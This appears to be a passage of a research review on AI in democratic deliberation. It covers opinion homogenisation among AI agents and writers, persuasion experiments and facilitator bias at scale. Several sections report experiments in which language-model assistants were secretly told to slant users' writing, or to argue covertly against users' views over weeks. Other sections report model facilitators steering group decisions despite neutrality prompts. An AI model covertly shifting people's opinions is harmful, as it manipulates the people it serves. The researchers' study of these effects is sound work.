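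These agents had nobody to represent, so they unsurprisingly began with similar views. In a further 60 runs, Flechtner gave each agent a viewpoint based on the survey answers of a cluster of real assembly members. The agents then started further apart than people do, but the index still did not improve. People in the assemblies had mostly moved closer in their policy rankings, whereas the agents came to agree more about the considerations but kept the same rankings. This pilot covered only three topics.

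Fadel, Fahs and colleagues (2026), in *Redundancy Is Not Independence*, measured how far agents drift when they write for several rounds without reading one another, which Flechtner's baseline runs do not show because they had no discussion. They created 25 agents with everyday roles, such as nurse or retiree, and starting positions balanced between the two sides. The agents discussed abortion, climate policy, immigration or the country's political direction for ten rounds. Every group was paired with the same agents working alone, each seeing only its own previous reply. A separate model placed every reply on a scale from −1 to 1, and the researchers calculated the variance, which is zero if all agents hold the same position.

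| What each agent read | Variance in round 1 | Variance in round 10 | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only its own replies | 0.573 | 0.324 | 44% |
| About six neighbours, mostly close by | 0.573 | 0.165 | 70% |
| Six or seven others, mostly in its own block | 0.573 | 0.097 | 82% |
| All 24 others | 0.573 | 0.075 | 86% |

In 98 of the 108 group runs, the agents ended with less varied views than the same agents did alone. The differences between the three kinds of group are less certain. The groups' average position moved further from neutral while the lone agents' moved closer, so the groups were not compromising. In 53 runs, every agent that still took a side ended on the same side, although about 12 of the 25 had started on each side. If the agents had represented real people, around a dozen people in each of those runs would have ended up with a representative that opposed them or took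 no side.

Fadel and colleagues also tested three ways to prevent this. The best one hid names and merged near-identical arguments. It also repeated points from a side that had almost disappeared, and let an agent change position only if it moved the same way whichever side's arguments it read first. This doubled the average final variance, from 0.113 to 0.226, but that was still lower than for agents working alone, and it delayed the main loss by only about one round.

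Flechtner's agents moved slightly apart and Fadel's converged sharply, but the two results may not conflict. Flechtner's agents started out alike, so they had little variety to lose, and they talked for only two rounds. Fadel and colleagues used three small models, which larger ones may outperform, and told about half the agents to favour information that confirmed their beliefs. Neither study used agents built from interviews with real individuals.

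Fadel and colleagues recommend collecting each agent's judgement before it reads the others', which Habermolt already does. Its agents write opinions from memory and never reply to one another. This keeps the opinions varied, but only by leaving out most of the discussion.

### What the represented person gains and loses

Agents would let people have a say in far more decisions than they could attend to on their own. Anthis and colleagues add that agents could discuss technical subjects that people would need long training to understand, or confidential information that a government could not share with the public.

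One experiment tested how 746 Americans felt about being represented by AI. Each helped set budgets for AI safety in three ways, in random order. They joined a discussion with four AI agents, had an agent interview them and take their place in the discussion, and gave their views to a single AI that wrote the budget. Average satisfaction was 7.6 out of 10 for taking part, 6.9 for being represented by an agent and 6.1 for the single AI. Participants rated the first two about equally fair. Some missed taking part when an agent represented them, and one wrote that "it felt like I had no agency in the discussion".

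People who sent an agent also changed their own budgets, by 13.9 percentage points on average, compared with 15.4 for those who took part themselves. The interview may have made them think, as the chatbot did before small-group discussions. But no comparison group only answered the survey twice, so part of both figures may be ordinary inconsistency in people's answers. The other members were all AI agents, so even the people who took part never met a person who disagreed with them.

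Agents fail the first of the three tests for escaping the trilemma, which requires participants to meet and answer opposing reasons, because a Habermolt user can read the winning statement but does not have to answer anyone. Lafont's objection to blind deference applies only partly, since an agent built from a citizen's own views gives her some reason to expect that it will decide as she would. Lafont's demand that citizens know the reasons for a decision is harder to meet, because an agent that attends 140 deliberations leaves its user with 140 sets of reasons she has not read. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* argues on similar grounds that AI should make it easier for people to take part without replacing human choice with machine judgement.

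Agents may have unequal influence even if each one represents its person accurately. Anthis and colleagues ran 5,947 budget discussions among agents for simulated people and varied the agents' instructions at random. Agents had more influence on the final budget if they wrote longer messages, cooperated less, stated their preferences as numbers or spoke later in the round. Agents that ran on Claude Opus 5 had the most influence and those on Mistral Large the least. On a site like Habermolt, which lets people bring their own agents, a person might therefore gain influence by choosing a better model. In the experiment with real people, participants liked being represented more when their agents were less cooperative, which suggests that many users would choose such agents. Organisers could give everyone the same model and limit how much each agent writes, but nobody has tested whether these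 measures would make influence equal.

Mass participation is the goal that agents come closest to meeting, because after the first interview another deliberation takes almost none of the person's time. But people still have to sign up, and 159 agents is far from a mass public. People who never answer an invitation to a mini-public may not answer an agent's questions either.

Agents could instead help people decide where to direct their limited attention. An agent given its user's views could search the 140 deliberations for the few where someone had raised a strong objection she had not considered, and invite her to answer it herself.

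## Loss of variety in wording and opinion

AI agents that deliberate with one another tend to lose much of the variety in their views. People who use a language model to write, discuss or agree on a statement might also become more alike in wording and opinion. Critics call this loss of variety homogenisation. The term is useful only when better reasons do not explain the loss, since a group that drops a bad argument also loses variety.

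Loss of variety can mean three things. People may come to write in a similar way while still disagreeing, their opinions may move closer together, or the group may produce fewer distinct arguments and proposals even if nobody changes sides. Similar wording does little harm if people still give different reasons, but a group cannot weigh arguments it does not hear.

### How researchers measure each kind

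In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) used 86 student essays on self-driving cars from 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The students had revised their drafts after feedback from an expert, and the researchers gave the same drafts and feedback to three language models. They then compared the word frequencies in each revision and its first draft using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 if the frequencies are identical and rises as the texts share fewer words. Most of the students' revisions scored 0.2 to 0.3. Claude Haiku's averaged 0.48, and many of GPT-5 mini's scored above 0.7.

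That measures how much each text changed, but not whether different people's texts became more alike. To test this, the researchers represented each essay's meaning as a list of numbers. The students' revisions moved their essays a short way in many directions, while the models' revisions moved them much further and all in roughly the same direction.

Opinions are simpler to compare when people rate them on a scale, because a fall in the standard deviation means that views have moved closer together. For written opinions, Zaghouani suggests sorting the contributions into clusters and calculating the entropy:

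H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + … + pₖ log pₖ)

Each p is the share of contributions in one cluster. With logarithms to base 2, two equal clusters give H = 1 and a 90–10 split gives 0.47. H falls by 0.14 when a 2% minority disappears and by 0.12 when a 50–50 split becomes 70–30, so an organiser who watches only H could miss the loss of a whole point of view.

Counting distinct arguments takes more work. Kim, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Argument Collapse*, collected 195 New York Times debates in which invited writers had answered the same question, 1,039 short essays in all. They put the questions to five models from different companies. Another model extracted each essay's main argument and judged which arguments substantially overlapped. The researchers then calculated the chance that an argument would have no match in a small sample from its debate:

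uniqueness = C(n − 1 − d, m − 1) ÷ C(n − 1, m − 1)

Here n is the number of arguments, d is the number of other arguments that overlap with this one, m is the sample size (five at most), and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a items. With nine writers and a sample of five, an argument scores 1 if no other writer shares it, 0.5 if one does, and 0.21 if two do. The average was 65.3% for people and 3.4% for the models.

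One debate asked whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness. All five models produced arguments for keeping up essential hygiene but giving up the pursuit of total sterility. Two of the nine human writers made much the same argument. Others wrote about hand washing that saves lives, advertisers who exploit social anxiety, standards that differ between cultures, and the religious meaning of purification. The newspaper presumably chose its writers partly for their differences, so nine ordinary people would probably repeat one another more, but the gap between the models and the writers seems too wide for that choice to explain.

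Language models can also make style more uniform without changing the core content, as in an analysis of 880,000 texts described in *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026). *The convergence paradox* points out that a loss of variety across a set of texts is not evidence about any one writer. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) gave some short-story writers ideas from a language model. Readers found these writers' stories more creative and better written, so no writer had a reason to refuse the help, but the stories also resembled one another more.

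### Rewriting in a common style

The way developers train language models partly explains this loss of variety. Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025), in *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*, argue that learning to predict the next word favours common phrasing over rare phrasing. Further training on human ratings makes answers more helpful but reduces variety further.

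Even a request to correct grammar can change what a text argues. One student in Abdulhai's dataset had concluded that "perhaps America is not ready for self-driving cars". Claude Haiku was asked only to correct the grammar, but it removed the "perhaps" and added that the country would not be ready until it could introduce the cars efficiently. When the researchers asked for minimal edits, the models still cut pronouns by 31% to 56%, which tends to turn personal experience into impersonal argument and is a loss in a deliberation.

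Writers rarely undo the changes AI makes to their text. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) asked 1,501 British adults to write paragraphs on political proposals. A model then wrote a version based on each person's rating, bullet points or full paragraph, which the person could edit to reflect their opinion. Participants edited only 23% of the AI's paragraphs, mostly lightly, and preferred the AI's version to their own 63% of the time.

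About 10,000 other people then rated the paragraphs without knowing that AI had written any of them. The AI-assisted paragraphs were more alike than the unassisted ones on 22 of 29 characteristics. For example, the standard deviation of how confident the writer seemed fell from 24.1 to 20.5 on a 100-point scale.

Some of these effects could help political equality. Writers who had seemed among the least confident seemed 18 points more confident with AI help, while those who had seemed the most confident gained less than three points. Readers also thought AI-assisted writers were better educated and more likely to be native English speakers. But the benefit depends on everyone using the same help. In a follow-up experiment, AI-assisted paragraphs moved readers' opinions 1.4 points further on a 100-point scale than unassisted ones, which would give people who used AI a small advantage over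 those who did not.

The assisted writers also came across as 4.5 points more extreme, which most of them said they would not want. Other experiments suggest that AI makes writing less extreme. Abdulhai and colleagues asked 100 people to write about whether money leads to happiness, and let 55 of them use a language model however they liked. About half of those 55 relied on it heavily, and their essays were 69% more likely to be neutral than those of people with no AI. In Kim and colleagues' debates on yes-or-no questions, 76% of human essays took a strong side, compared with 63% of the models' essays.

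The results probably differ because the models had different amounts of information about the writer's views. In the British experiment, the model had the writer's position and produced a polished case for it. Kim and colleagues gave the models only a question, and the heavy users in the essay experiment may have offered little more. If so, AI help would exaggerate the views of people who have already made up their minds and blur the views of people who haven't. However, the essay experiment is weaker evidence than it looks because participants chose how much to use the model, and those with no strong opinion may have been the most willing to let it write for them.

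### Suggestions that change the writer's mind

If a model changes only the text, people still hold their original opinions and can defend them later. Several experiments suggest that models can also change the opinions themselves.

For *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 Americans to write a post on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote unaided. The others had an assistant based on GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. Whenever they paused for three quarters of a second, it suggested a continuation, which they could accept word by word. The researchers had secretly instructed the assistant to argue to one group that social media is good for society and to the other that it is bad.

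People with the favourable assistant were twice as likely as the unaided writers to argue that social media was good, and the critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction. In a survey after the task, 45% of those with the favourable assistant said that social media was good for society, compared with 35% of the unaided writers. Both assistants shifted opinions by about d = 0.2, a small effect. Participants wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggestion, so few had simply let the assistant write for them. Even among those whose views the assistant contradicted, only 30% noticed that its suggestions were unbalanced.

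The experiment used a deliberately slanted model and a subject on which few people have fixed views. A later study led by Cornell researchers also used slanted suggestions. PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* reports that people's attitudes moved by nearly half a point on a five-point scale, even if they accepted none of the suggestions. Scientific American reports that participants did not notice the shift and that warning them did not prevent it.

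Warnings seem to work better in conversation. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) describes experiments in which reading a general warning beforehand gave participants some protection against a model that tried to change their attitudes. People can resist an argument if they recognise it as one, but they may not see a suggested ending to their own sentence that way.

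The strongest evidence that ordinary use has little effect comes from an eight-week experiment with 3,160 American voters. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a chatbot and paid people to use it for everyday tasks. For one group, the chatbot argued against each person's view on a universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. A second group used an unmodified chatbot. A third group also used an unmodified chatbot, then had one final conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

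Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a monthly payment of $1,500, the covert argument made a difference of about one percentage point and the open one about 21. The covert version failed mostly because the subject came up too rarely. Even after the researchers added economic news and conversation starters to encourage it, 40% of the people in the covert group never saw a basic income mentioned.

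This is reassuring about chatbots in general but much less so about AI mediation. In a deliberation, the organisers choose the subject and everybody has agreed to discuss it, so the model can address it from the start. A participant who spends 15 minutes on a question with an AI mediator is more like the people who had the open conversation, although a mediator that does not try to persuade should have a smaller effect.

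### What everyone can accept

A mediator that drafts a text for a group to endorse can also reduce variety by leaving out anything that somebody might reject.

Suppose a statement makes four claims, and each person accepts each claim with probability 0.95, independently of the others. Five people make 20 judgments, and the probability that nobody objects is 0.95²⁰, or 36%. With 100 people there are 400 judgments, and the probability falls to about one in 800 million.

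The mediator can make it more likely that everyone accepts a statement by removing claims or making them vaguer. If each person independently has a 95% chance of accepting a claim, five people will all accept it 77% of the time, but 100 people will do so less than 1% of the time. For an even chance that all 100 accept it, each person's chance would need to be 99.3%. "Young people should take an interest in politics" might reach that, but "the voting age should be 16" would not. The mediator is most likely to remove specific claims and claims that only a minority cares about.

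The assumption of independence is artificial, because somebody who rejects one claim about prisons will probably reject related ones, so the objections come from fewer people. If everyone either accepted all four claims or rejected all four, all five people in a group would accept every claim 77% of the time instead of 36%.

A lower threshold weakens the effect much more. Under the original assumptions, each person accepts the whole statement with probability 81%. An organiser who needs support from three quarters of 100 people would get it about 96% of the time without dropping any of the four claims. The Habermas Machine does not require unanimity either, because it chooses among drafts by election.

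There is still some pressure towards familiar claims, because a draft that pleases most people has an advantage over one with an unusual point. Kim and colleagues found that evaluators based on human preferences favoured common arguments, and also favoured essays by language models over those by people. A mediator that used such an evaluator to choose among drafts would tend to discard the rarer points. The bland winning statements on Habermolt may be an example of this.

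### Learning or pressure

Convergence of opinion alone is not evidence of homogenisation. Suppose five people rate a proposal 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 out of 7, and after a discussion they all rate it 4, so the standard deviation falls to zero. They may have learned that the proposal costs more than its supporters thought and harms fewer people than its opponents feared, or they may have gone along with a confidently worded summary.

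Enríquez and colleagues argue that people in good deliberations move towards more moderate views because they hear other perspectives and have to justify their own, not because anyone presses them to conform. They cite evidence that participants gain factual knowledge and that hostility between political opponents falls for some time afterwards. Opinions also converged in the Habermas Machine trials, and researchers can use three checks to tell whether this came from learning or pressure.

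The most common check is a control group, which shows whether the AI caused the change, but its value depends on what that group receives. Tessler and colleagues had people read one another's opinions, Li and colleagues had them write alone or watch a video, and Velez and colleagues gave them an unmodified chatbot. Jakesch and colleagues compared their assistant only with no assistant, so people may have changed their minds because they came across new arguments or because they typed out someone else's. A group that read the same arguments as a plain list would have helped to separate these explanations. The researchers did notice that the assistant affected people's writing from the first sentence, whereas gradual persuasion should have had a growing effect.

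A delayed survey can show whether a change lasts after the conversation ends. Jakesch and colleagues did not run one, and Tessler and colleagues measured opinions at the end of the session. Velez and colleagues did follow up with participants in a smaller test, which paid them to discuss social media with a chatbot that was either balanced or instructed to be positive. The positive chatbot moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations, of which 0.10 remained three weeks later. The effect lasted even though the chatbot's account was one-sided, so a lasting change is not necessarily well-founded.

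The most direct check is to ask people to explain their new view and the best objection to it in their own words. Someone who learned something should manage this more easily than someone whose view merely drifted. The check is imperfect because people are good at inventing reasons afterwards. Researchers who study AI persuasion mostly ask how far people agree, not why. The Deliberative Reason Index, which Flechtner used on AI agents, comes closer to measuring why because it links people's policy rankings to their reasons. An experiment on AI mediation could combine it with a control group and a survey some weeks later.

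### Keeping disagreement in view

Organisers can reduce each kind of homogenisation, but the obvious remedies are often weak. Röttger and colleagues told some writers that AI tends to make people's opinions seem more extreme, but this made no reliable difference to how often they edited or preferred the AI's text. Instructing the model to preserve the writer's position did not help either. Having the model write several versions, then picking the one predicted to seem closest to the writer's own position, cut the exaggeration from 7.4 points to 3.4. But writers then preferred the AI's text only 49% of the time, down from 59%, partly because it also made them seem less clear and less confident.

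Letting people write first is probably more effective. The distortion was about half as large when the model received a full paragraph as when it received only a rating. In the essay experiment, people who used AI only for information or advice wrote essays much like those of people without it, although they chose to use it that way rather than being assigned to. An organiser who needs tidied versions for sorting can still show other participants the originals.

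A facilitator can also play devil's advocate, and the chatroom bot that added missing arguments widened the discussion. But models can miss many of the arguments people make. When Kim and colleagues asked models for essays that differed as widely as possible, a typical model covered only about half of the distinct arguments that people had made. All five models together covered 98% of the arguments that several writers shared but only 68% of those that a single writer made. If one model plays devil's advocate in 800 rooms, it will probably raise many of the same common objections in all of them. Organisers could collect objections from participants beforehand for the facilitator to use, which would also give the public some say in which objections are raised.

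Statements need a different kind of protection against losing variety. Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia's *Generative Social Choice* prompts the model to write a strong, detailed opinion with a single clear position, and normally rejects statements shorter than eight or ten words. This works when the output is a list of statements. A single statement for the whole group can instead report disagreements alongside agreements, as Zaghouani's "tension" line would.

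A statement that reports disagreement can win wider endorsement than one that takes a side. If 60 people out of 100 want the voting age lowered to 16, the claim that it should be lowered would fail almost any test of general acceptance. But nearly all 100 could accept as accurate a statement that 60 want it lowered and 40 do not, with the main reason on each side. Organisers could also let people vote on each claim separately, so that one unpopular claim does not lead people to reject the rest and readers can see how much support each one had.

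## Facilitator bias across many groups

A mediator steers a group when the mediator, rather than the participants' own arguments, changes what the group decides. This can happen even if the group keeps its full variety of opinion. An accidental habit of speech can be enough to steer a group, even if the mediator has no opinion or motive. A slight bias hardly matters in one meeting, but when copies of one language model run thousands of meetings, the same bias can enter all of them.

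### Steering without arguing

Human moderators can steer discussions too. Spada and Vreeland (2013), in *Who Moderates the Moderators?*, describe moderators who summarise or reframe what participants have said. One of the researchers attended budget meetings in Porto Alegre, Brazil, and saw moderators interrupt, shout, arrange the agenda to suit themselves and threaten people.

Software can do the less noticeable of these things without anyone intending it. *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026) gives examples from two Google DeepMind experiments. Groups of three discussed how to divide a donation among three charities, often with a language model as facilitator.

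A facilitator influences a group partly through whom it calls on. Calling on people can bring out facts that the group would otherwise miss, as in the host-city experiment by Alsobay and colleagues. In one of the charity discussions, a participant called Bear was the first to propose a split, and the facilitator invited the other two to react to it, which made Bear's proposal the starting point.

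Repetition has a similar effect. The same group was deciding how to split money among two animal charities and a housing charity for orphans. Bear wanted 40% for each animal charity and 20% for the orphans. Another member had split everything between the animal charities but said they could "definitely change". The facilitator, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, brought up the 50/50/0 split in each of its next five messages, and all three members accepted it.

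The wording of the options also matters. Gemini asked whether anyone wanted to argue for a "smaller symbolic percentage" for the orphans, which made Bear's 20% sound like a token gesture. In another group, OpenAI's GPT-5 mini opened by offering three splits, labelled "equal", "urgent need" and "prevention & long-term", before participants had proposed anything. Two participants later answered by choosing one of its options.

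Finally, a facilitator can end the argument by declaring that the group agrees. Gemini announced a unanimous decision less than three minutes into the discussion about animals and orphans, and the members spent the remaining time, more than two minutes, congratulating one another.

A facilitator can also steer a group by mistake. As facilitator, GPT-5 mini kept averaging its group's proposals and asking everyone to accept the result. One member wrote "40-40-20" and then explained that the 20 was for the rainforest charity, but the model counted the rainforest's share as 40. Its last proposal therefore gave the rainforest 21% when the correct average was 14%.

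Parisi and colleagues picked these transcripts to illustrate patterns, and the animal lovers might have left the orphans with nothing even without a facilitator. To find out whether a facilitator changes decisions, researchers have to compare many groups with and without one.

### Dividing real money among charities

The two experiments had 846 participants, or 879 if those who took part twice are counted twice. In each of three rounds, group members saw three of nine charities, privately divided a budget among them, discussed the division by text for five minutes, and privately divided the budget again. Google DeepMind donated $7,200 to the charities according to these decisions. Groups that agreed more had more influence on the donations, so participants had a reason to look for agreement.

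The first experiment, with 204 participants in 68 groups, compared Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 4.5 Haiku and GPT-5 mini as facilitators. All three had the same short instruction to help the group agree on an exact split. Every group worked with each facilitator once, in random order.

The second experiment, with 675 participants in 225 groups, used only Gemini and compared two facilitation strategies against having no facilitator. One facilitator summarised the discussion. The other used a list of common problems, such as one person dominating or the group agreeing without giving reasons, with a suggested response to each. Again, every group experienced all three conditions.

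To measure consensus, the researchers used Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic that compares the disagreement within a group with the disagreement expected by chance:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

On the rescaled agreement measure, 100 means three identical allocations and 25 means the agreement expected by chance. The table shows the main results of the second experiment.

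| Result per discussion | No facilitator | Summarising facilitator | Problem-spotting facilitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in consensus score | 28.9 | 31.8 | 26.4 |
| Messages from the three participants | 15.0 | 14.0 | 14.0 |
| Words written by the facilitator | 0 | 186 | 120 |
| Inequality (variance in messages per member) | 2.22 | 2.39 | 2.14 |
| "I felt heard and understood", out of 5 | 4.5 | 4.4 | 4.4 |
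| Share given to the Global Fund for Women, compared with no facilitator | – | −3.8 points | −5.5 points |

Facilitation did not significantly improve consensus. More than half the groups without a facilitator already ended in complete agreement, which left little room for improvement.

Members' message counts differed about as much in groups with the problem-spotting facilitator as in groups with no facilitator. The problem-spotting facilitator had instructions to look for uneven participation, and it chose to invite a quiet member 251 times in 225 discussions, although it did not post a message every time.

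Yet most participants preferred having a facilitator, and many said it made the discussion more inclusive. This was the second most common reason for preferring either strategy (90 comments about the summariser and 106 about the problem-spotter). People who preferred no facilitator never gave inclusion as a reason. Parisi and colleagues call this an "illusion of inclusion". But the evidence for the illusion is mixed because, according to the ratings in the table, people felt no more heard with a facilitator than without one. It seems that people who liked the facilitator cited its polite questions and its recaps of everybody's view, but that these did not change how included the average participant felt.

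Groups gave the Global Fund for Women 5.5 percentage points less of their budget with the problem-spotting facilitator than with no facilitator, and 3.8 points less with the summariser. Three charities shared each budget, so the average share was 33%, and the larger shift was about a sixth of that. The fund still received $838 of the $7,200, slightly more than an equal one-ninth share, but it would probably have received more if no group had had a facilitator.

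The prompts told both facilitators to be neutral. The summariser was not to suggest allocations or introduce ideas, and the problem-spotter was not to lead or persuade. Such instructions are evidently not enough to make a model's effect neutral.

The finding needs confirmation, because the researchers had not planned the experiment around it and describe the analysis as exploratory. Nine charities and two strategies allow 18 comparisons, and if these were independent, there would be a 60% chance that at least one would pass the usual one-in-20 test by luck. The result for the women's fund is much stronger, since each shift had less than a one-in-a-thousand probability of arising by chance. But the two shifts are not fully independent evidence, because both are measured against the same groups without a facilitator. If those groups happened to be unusually generous to the fund, both facilitators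 would appear to have lowered its share.

The cause is also uncertain. Based on the transcripts, Parisi and colleagues think the facilitators restated unusual proposals and made them seem more legitimate. Shifts were also larger for charities on which people's allocations varied more, which fits this explanation. However, repeating unusual proposals would lower a charity's share only if most of those proposals were low, and the researchers did not establish this.

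Not every effect of a facilitator is steering. The facilitator that Córdova and colleagues tested led more groups to the best job candidate, and few people would object to that. If the problem-spotting facilitator got people to give reasons, and those reasons changed their minds, some of the shift came from the participants' own arguments. But participants used words such as "because", "think" and "why" about as often without a facilitator as with one, which is a small piece of evidence against this explanation.

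The experiments tested only short discussions between people who mostly agreed, and had no human facilitator for comparison. All three models are also old and small by the standards of late 2026. In a longer discussion, a facilitator would have more chances to steer, but participants would have more time to notice and object. The Habermas Machine's developers looked for a slant in its statements in hour-long sessions and found no significant one.

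### How a small bias in rewriting grows

The charity facilitators spoke to each group separately, so a bias in one discussion could not reach another. Other designs would pass messages between people or groups through a language model that edits, translates or summarises them. People would then respond to the edited messages, and the model would edit their responses too.

In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) first measured how much bias AI editing adds. They asked nine language models from five families to draft or improve social media posts based on short texts people had written on 13 contested topics, while keeping the writer's meaning. They then used software to score each original and edited version from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour), and defined bias as the difference between the two scores.

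The models did not preserve opinions exactly. One of Google's Gemma models moved posts towards support on five of the six topics in the main test, including feminism and abortion, and away from support on atheism. Models from different companies mostly shifted posts in the same direction, perhaps because developers train them on much of the same internet text.

The models' stated opinions did not reliably predict how they would edit posts (the correlation was 0.41). On atheism, they expressed favourable views but tended to shift other people's posts against it. An organiser who tests a model only with an opinion questionnaire could therefore miss its effect as a mediator. The software that scored the posts also made errors, and put about 87% of the human-written posts on the correct side.

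Tsirtsis and colleagues then used a mathematical model of opinion change that the sociologist Noah Friedkin and the mathematician Eugene Johnsen published in 1990. Time passes in rounds. In every round, each person combines the opinion they started with and the opinions they read from others:

new opinion = λ × original opinion + (1 − λ) × average opinion read

Here λ is the person's stubbornness, between 0 and 1. Someone with λ = 0.3 gives 30% of the weight to their original opinion and 70% to what they read. Without AI, people read what others actually think. With AI, each message moves part of the way towards a point c that the AI treats as neutral:

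opinion read = (1 − p) × writer's opinion + p × c

The number p measures how strongly the AI influences people's opinions. Tsirtsis and colleagues compare the AI to an "invisible neighbor" who talks to everyone and never changes its mind.

Suppose that opinions run from 0 to 100 and the average starts at 50. If the AI's neutral point is 80 and p is 0.1, editing everybody's messages once moves the average message by 0.1 × 30, or three points. With λ = 0.3, the average opinion then develops as follows:

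| Round | Average opinion |
|---|---|
| Start | 50.0 |
| 1 | 52.1 |
| 2 | 53.4 |
| 3 | 54.3 |
| 4 | 54.8 |
| Eventually | 55.7 |

The shift is smaller than three points at first, because people hold on to some of their original opinion. It then grows because in every round the AI edits messages that already reflect its earlier influence. It stops growing when people's attachment to their original opinions balances the AI's influence.

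If everyone is equally stubborn and everyone has the same total influence on others, the final shift is the one-off bias multiplied by:

(1 − λ) ÷ (λ + (1 − λ) × p)

In the example this factor is 0.7 ÷ 0.37, or about 1.9, so a three-point bias becomes a shift of 5.7 points. If people were more easily persuaded (λ = 0.1), the factor would be 4.7 and the shift about 14 points. With λ = 0.5 the factor would be 0.9, and the shift would be slightly smaller than the one-off bias. A small bias therefore grows only among people who are fairly open to changing their minds, and deliberation requires that openness.

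The researchers also simulated this on a network of about 80,000 Twitter users with 1.7 million connections, using biases they had measured in the Gemma model. When 60% of the users let the model edit all their posts, the final shift in average opinion was up to 8.9 times the one-off bias. The shift was largest when the public was almost evenly divided and the AI favoured the smaller side.

No people took part in the simulations, so the factor of 8.9 depends on how well the equation describes real behaviour. Other researchers have tested the original equation on real groups, but not with an AI mediating the discussion. In a real debate, people also hear things that no AI has edited.

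A group that uses the Habermas Machine goes through only one round of critiques, so a bias has little time to build up. The model better fits Landemore's rotating assemblies, in which AI would carry arguments from one assembly to the next. In the example above, four rounds are enough to produce 84% of the eventual shift.

### Why scale changes the problem

Even if no message passes between groups, the same bias in all of them adds up in the overall result.

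Suppose each facilitator shifts a group's result by some amount, in either direction. Across all possible facilitators, these biases have an average of zero and a variance of s², so a typical bias has size s. Let r be the correlation between any two facilitators' biases, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. An organiser runs m groups, each with a different facilitator, and averages the results.

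The variance of the average bias is the sum of m variances of s² and m(m − 1) covariances of r × s², divided by m². This simplifies to:

variance of the average bias = s² × (r + (1 − r) ÷ m)

Adding groups shrinks the term containing m but does not change r. The table shows the standard deviation of the average bias as a percentage of s.

| Correlation between facilitators (r) | 10 groups | 1,000 groups |
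|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32% | 3% |
| 0.1 | 44% | 32% |
| 0.5 | 74% | 71% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |

Suppose a typical facilitator moves a group by five points. With 1,000 facilitators, the typical error in the overall result is less than 0.2 points if they are independent, but stays near five if they are copies of one model. The correlation between copies is slightly below 1, because their output varies from run to run and each group is different, but averaging removes only this variation and leaves the bias they share.

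Participants could hardly notice a small facilitator bias. If a facilitator moves 2% of people from no to yes, a group of ten changes by an average of one vote every five meetings. Across a country, the same bias turns a 51–49 defeat into a 51–49 victory.

Human facilitators have large effects too. Humphreys, Masters and Sandbu (2006), in *The Role of Leaders in Democratic Deliberations*, studied a national forum in São Tomé and Príncipe whose organisers randomly assigned discussion leaders to meetings. On many questions, the choice of leader explained more than a third of the variation between meetings. The leaders also reported their meetings' conclusions, so some of this effect may have come from the reports rather than the discussions. In private surveys, average opinion changed significantly on only one question, the preferred tax rate, as one would expect if the leaders pulled different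 meetings in different directions.

In a 2007 experiment by Spada and Vreeland, 107 Yale students discussed the requirements for their course in 24 groups and then voted on them, without knowing that they were in an experiment. Spada and Vreeland randomly assigned moderators to stay neutral or to read out three short statements in favour of replacing two of the three short papers with a long one. In groups with neutral moderators, 17% voted for this change. Support was about 20 points higher in groups whose moderator argued for it. The experiment shows how far people follow a moderator who openly takes sides, but not how much a neutral-sounding moderator steers them. Spada and Vreeland also cite an experiment by Farrar and colleagues in which moderators kept their views to themselves. Whether those moderators were active or passive made no robust difference to participants' opinions.

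Human facilitators have the advantage that their biases differ, but those biases are not independent, because an organiser usually recruits facilitators from similar backgrounds, trains them together and gives them the same guide. If their biases have a correlation of only 0.1, then 1,000 facilitators reduce the error no more than about ten independent ones would. The correlation is probably modest for human facilitators and is close to 1 for AI facilitators, but none of these studies measured either.

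Humphreys and colleagues compared meetings under different leaders and had no meetings without one, so they could not have detected a bias that all the leaders shared. They acknowledge that they could not assess the total effect of leadership. Comparing copies of one model with each other would also miss a bias that all the copies share. If a shared bias moves every group five points in the same direction, the groups will look consistent, and an organiser might mistake their agreement for evidence that the conclusion is sound.

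### Detecting and reducing a shared bias

One remedy is to divide the groups among several models. If five models each run a fifth of the groups and their biases are unrelated, the typical error falls to 45% of s. But Tsirtsis and colleagues found that models from different companies are mostly biased in the same direction. If the correlation between the models is 0.8, using five reduces the error only to 92% of s.

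Mixing models would also treat groups in the same event differently. In the first charity experiment, Claude 4.5 Haiku posted about two messages in each discussion, while GPT-5 mini posted five and wrote almost six times as many words as the three participants together. Random assignment would give every group the same chance of each model, but some groups would still have a facilitator that writes far more than they do.

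Another remedy is to leave some groups without a facilitator and compare their results with those of the others. Of these remedies, only this one can measure a bias shared by every model, but small events cannot measure it well. If groups' results have a standard deviation of 20 points and an organiser leaves 50 of 100 groups without a facilitator, the facilitator would have to shift results by about 11 points for the organiser to have an 80% chance of detecting the shift.

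A shared facilitator bias is more dangerous in a very large event, but it is also easier to detect, because only a small share of the groups would have to meet without a facilitator. Detecting a one-point shift would take about 3,100 such groups. If a tenth of the French population met in groups of a dozen, that would be about 0.6% of the groups.

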